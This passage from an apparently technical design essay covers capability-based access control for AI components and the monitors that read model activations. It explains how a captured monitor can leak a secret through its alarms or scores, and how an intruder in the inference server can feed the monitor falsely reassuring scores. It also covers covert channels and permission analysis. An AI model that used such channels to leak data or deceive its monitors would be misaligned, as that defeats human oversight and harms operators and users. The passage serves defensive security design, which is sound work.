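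A monitor's verdict can leak information in the same way as the bill. Suppose an attacker controls a monitor that reads raw activations, and can also see its alarms. A password of 12 random characters contains about 79 bits, so the monitor can leak it by raising or withholding an alarm on each of 79 messages. A monitor that reports a 16-bit score for each message needs only five messages, and one that writes explanations needs only one sentence. The capability in the illustration makes this much harder because the server computes the score, so a captured monitor cannot choose it.

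Permission checks alone cannot close this route. Tran-Truong and colleagues prove this for any check based on the actor, purpose, labels and destination, but not on the data's content or amount. If such a check allows a harmless message to a destination that outsiders can see, it must also allow one containing a secret, because nothing it checks distinguishes the two. This explains the nine leaks through code review comments. Their proof concerns agents' actions, but the same reasoning applies to a monitor's scores.

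The budget of 200 results does account for the amount, so it can limit the leak but not end it. A filter that reads the content can catch more, but in one of Tran-Truong and colleagues' tests, a filter that stopped every leak also blocked four of the five legitimate tasks.

Lampson proposes that a confined program keep no memory between calls, call only programs that are trusted or equally confined, and let its customer control what goes on the bill it issues. For a monitor, these rules would mean clearing its memory between sessions, denying it network access and fixing the format of its verdicts.

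Covert channels are harder to block. According to lecture slides from Purdue University, Steven Lipner concluded in a 1975 reply to Lampson that closing covert channels would slow a system down unreasonably, while closing the other routes would add little overhead. Similarly, salting or partitioning an inference server's prefix cache closes a timing leak but slows replies. Lampson's less demanding alternative is to accept some leakage and limit how much information a covert channel can carry.

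### Predicting who can gain access

Before approving a set of permissions, an operator may want to know whether a component could ever acquire a right it does not have now. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman proved in *Protection in Operating Systems* (1976) that no algorithm can answer this for every system. The rules for creating objects and changing rights can imitate any computer program, so predicting whether a component will acquire a right is as hard as predicting whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational Work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, later found two errors in the 1976 paper, including one in a proof about a restricted class of systems, but the general result still holds.

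Miller points out that the result shows only that some sets of rules are impossible to analyse, and that at least three known protection systems can be checked. People sometimes misread the result to mean that no system can be checked. According to O'Reilly's *Chapter 3. Foundational Results*, Jones, Lipton and Snyder in the same year presented a system that can be checked in time proportional to its size.

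An operator can therefore keep the question answerable by choosing simple rules. In the illustration, only the policy service creates new capabilities, and delegation can remove rights but not add them. To find out whether the subagent could ever read raw activations, the operator checks whether the policy service could grant it that right, and whether any component with that right could delegate it to the subagent, directly or through other components.

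This search covers permissions but not authority. An operator could safely assume that every component passes all its information to every component it can contact, but that would rule out almost any useful system. Miller instead assumes the worst of most components and relies on the known behaviour of a few. An operator can reasonably assume that a fixed probe will return only its score, but can assume far less about a language model with access to raw activations.

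### A compromised server

The design depends on the server enforcing the table of bits. Miller calls the platform that enforces the rules a central point of failure for every program that runs on it. An intruder who controls the inference server can read any activation, ignore expiry dates and send the monitor a reassuring score. Attestation does not rule this out, because the approved software may have a flaw that lets the intruder in.

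The operator can reduce the damage from a break-in by running the subagent on a different server from the main model. A break-in at the subagent's server then does not expose the activations computed from the user's files. This costs more because the second server needs its own hardware. Each capability should also specify the server on which it is valid.

Checks on tool calls should run in a gateway outside the inference server. An intruder in that server could change the main model's tool calls, but the gateway would still block any email sending the user's files to an unapproved address.

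### Whether fine-grained rights cost too much

Fine-grained rights may not need as much storage and computing time as critics often claim. Hardy, who worked for the company behind the capability system KeyKOS, reports that KeyKOS systems performed very well and were usually smaller than comparable systems based on access lists, because capabilities replaced many other mechanisms. Before building KeyKOS, his team had expected capabilities to fill most of the storage. Recent measurements also suggest that permission checks take little time. Every check in AgentCap took less than 0.2 milliseconds, and DelegateGuard needed one or two microseconds per decision. Checking one signature would add about 0.05% to the time that a model needed to process a long prompt in Addagada's prefix-caching test.

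Writing and maintaining the rules takes much more effort. In tests of DelegateGuard, adding one unnecessary outside destination for convenience let 30 of 45 attacks succeed, while some other mistakes blocked every legitimate task. Suresh and Gao found that two conflicting rules in one of their own policies prevented any agent from ever obtaining the capability to delete customers. Noyan used a language model to generate 600 sample office tasks for an invented company and found 46 cases in which the company's policy did not allow what a task needed. Revising the policy and the tasks together reduced the number to three. Operators should expect to test and correct a policy as they would any other software.

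Rules for internal state should be simpler than rules for tools. An office agent may use dozens of tools for tasks that nobody can list in advance. The coding assistant's access matrix covers only five components and four kinds of internal state, and most components never need to read or change most of that state. The operator should first require narrow, short-lived capabilities for writes to weights, writes to activations and raw reads, because these can do the most damage. A right to receive an approved probe's scores could last for a whole session at little extra risk.
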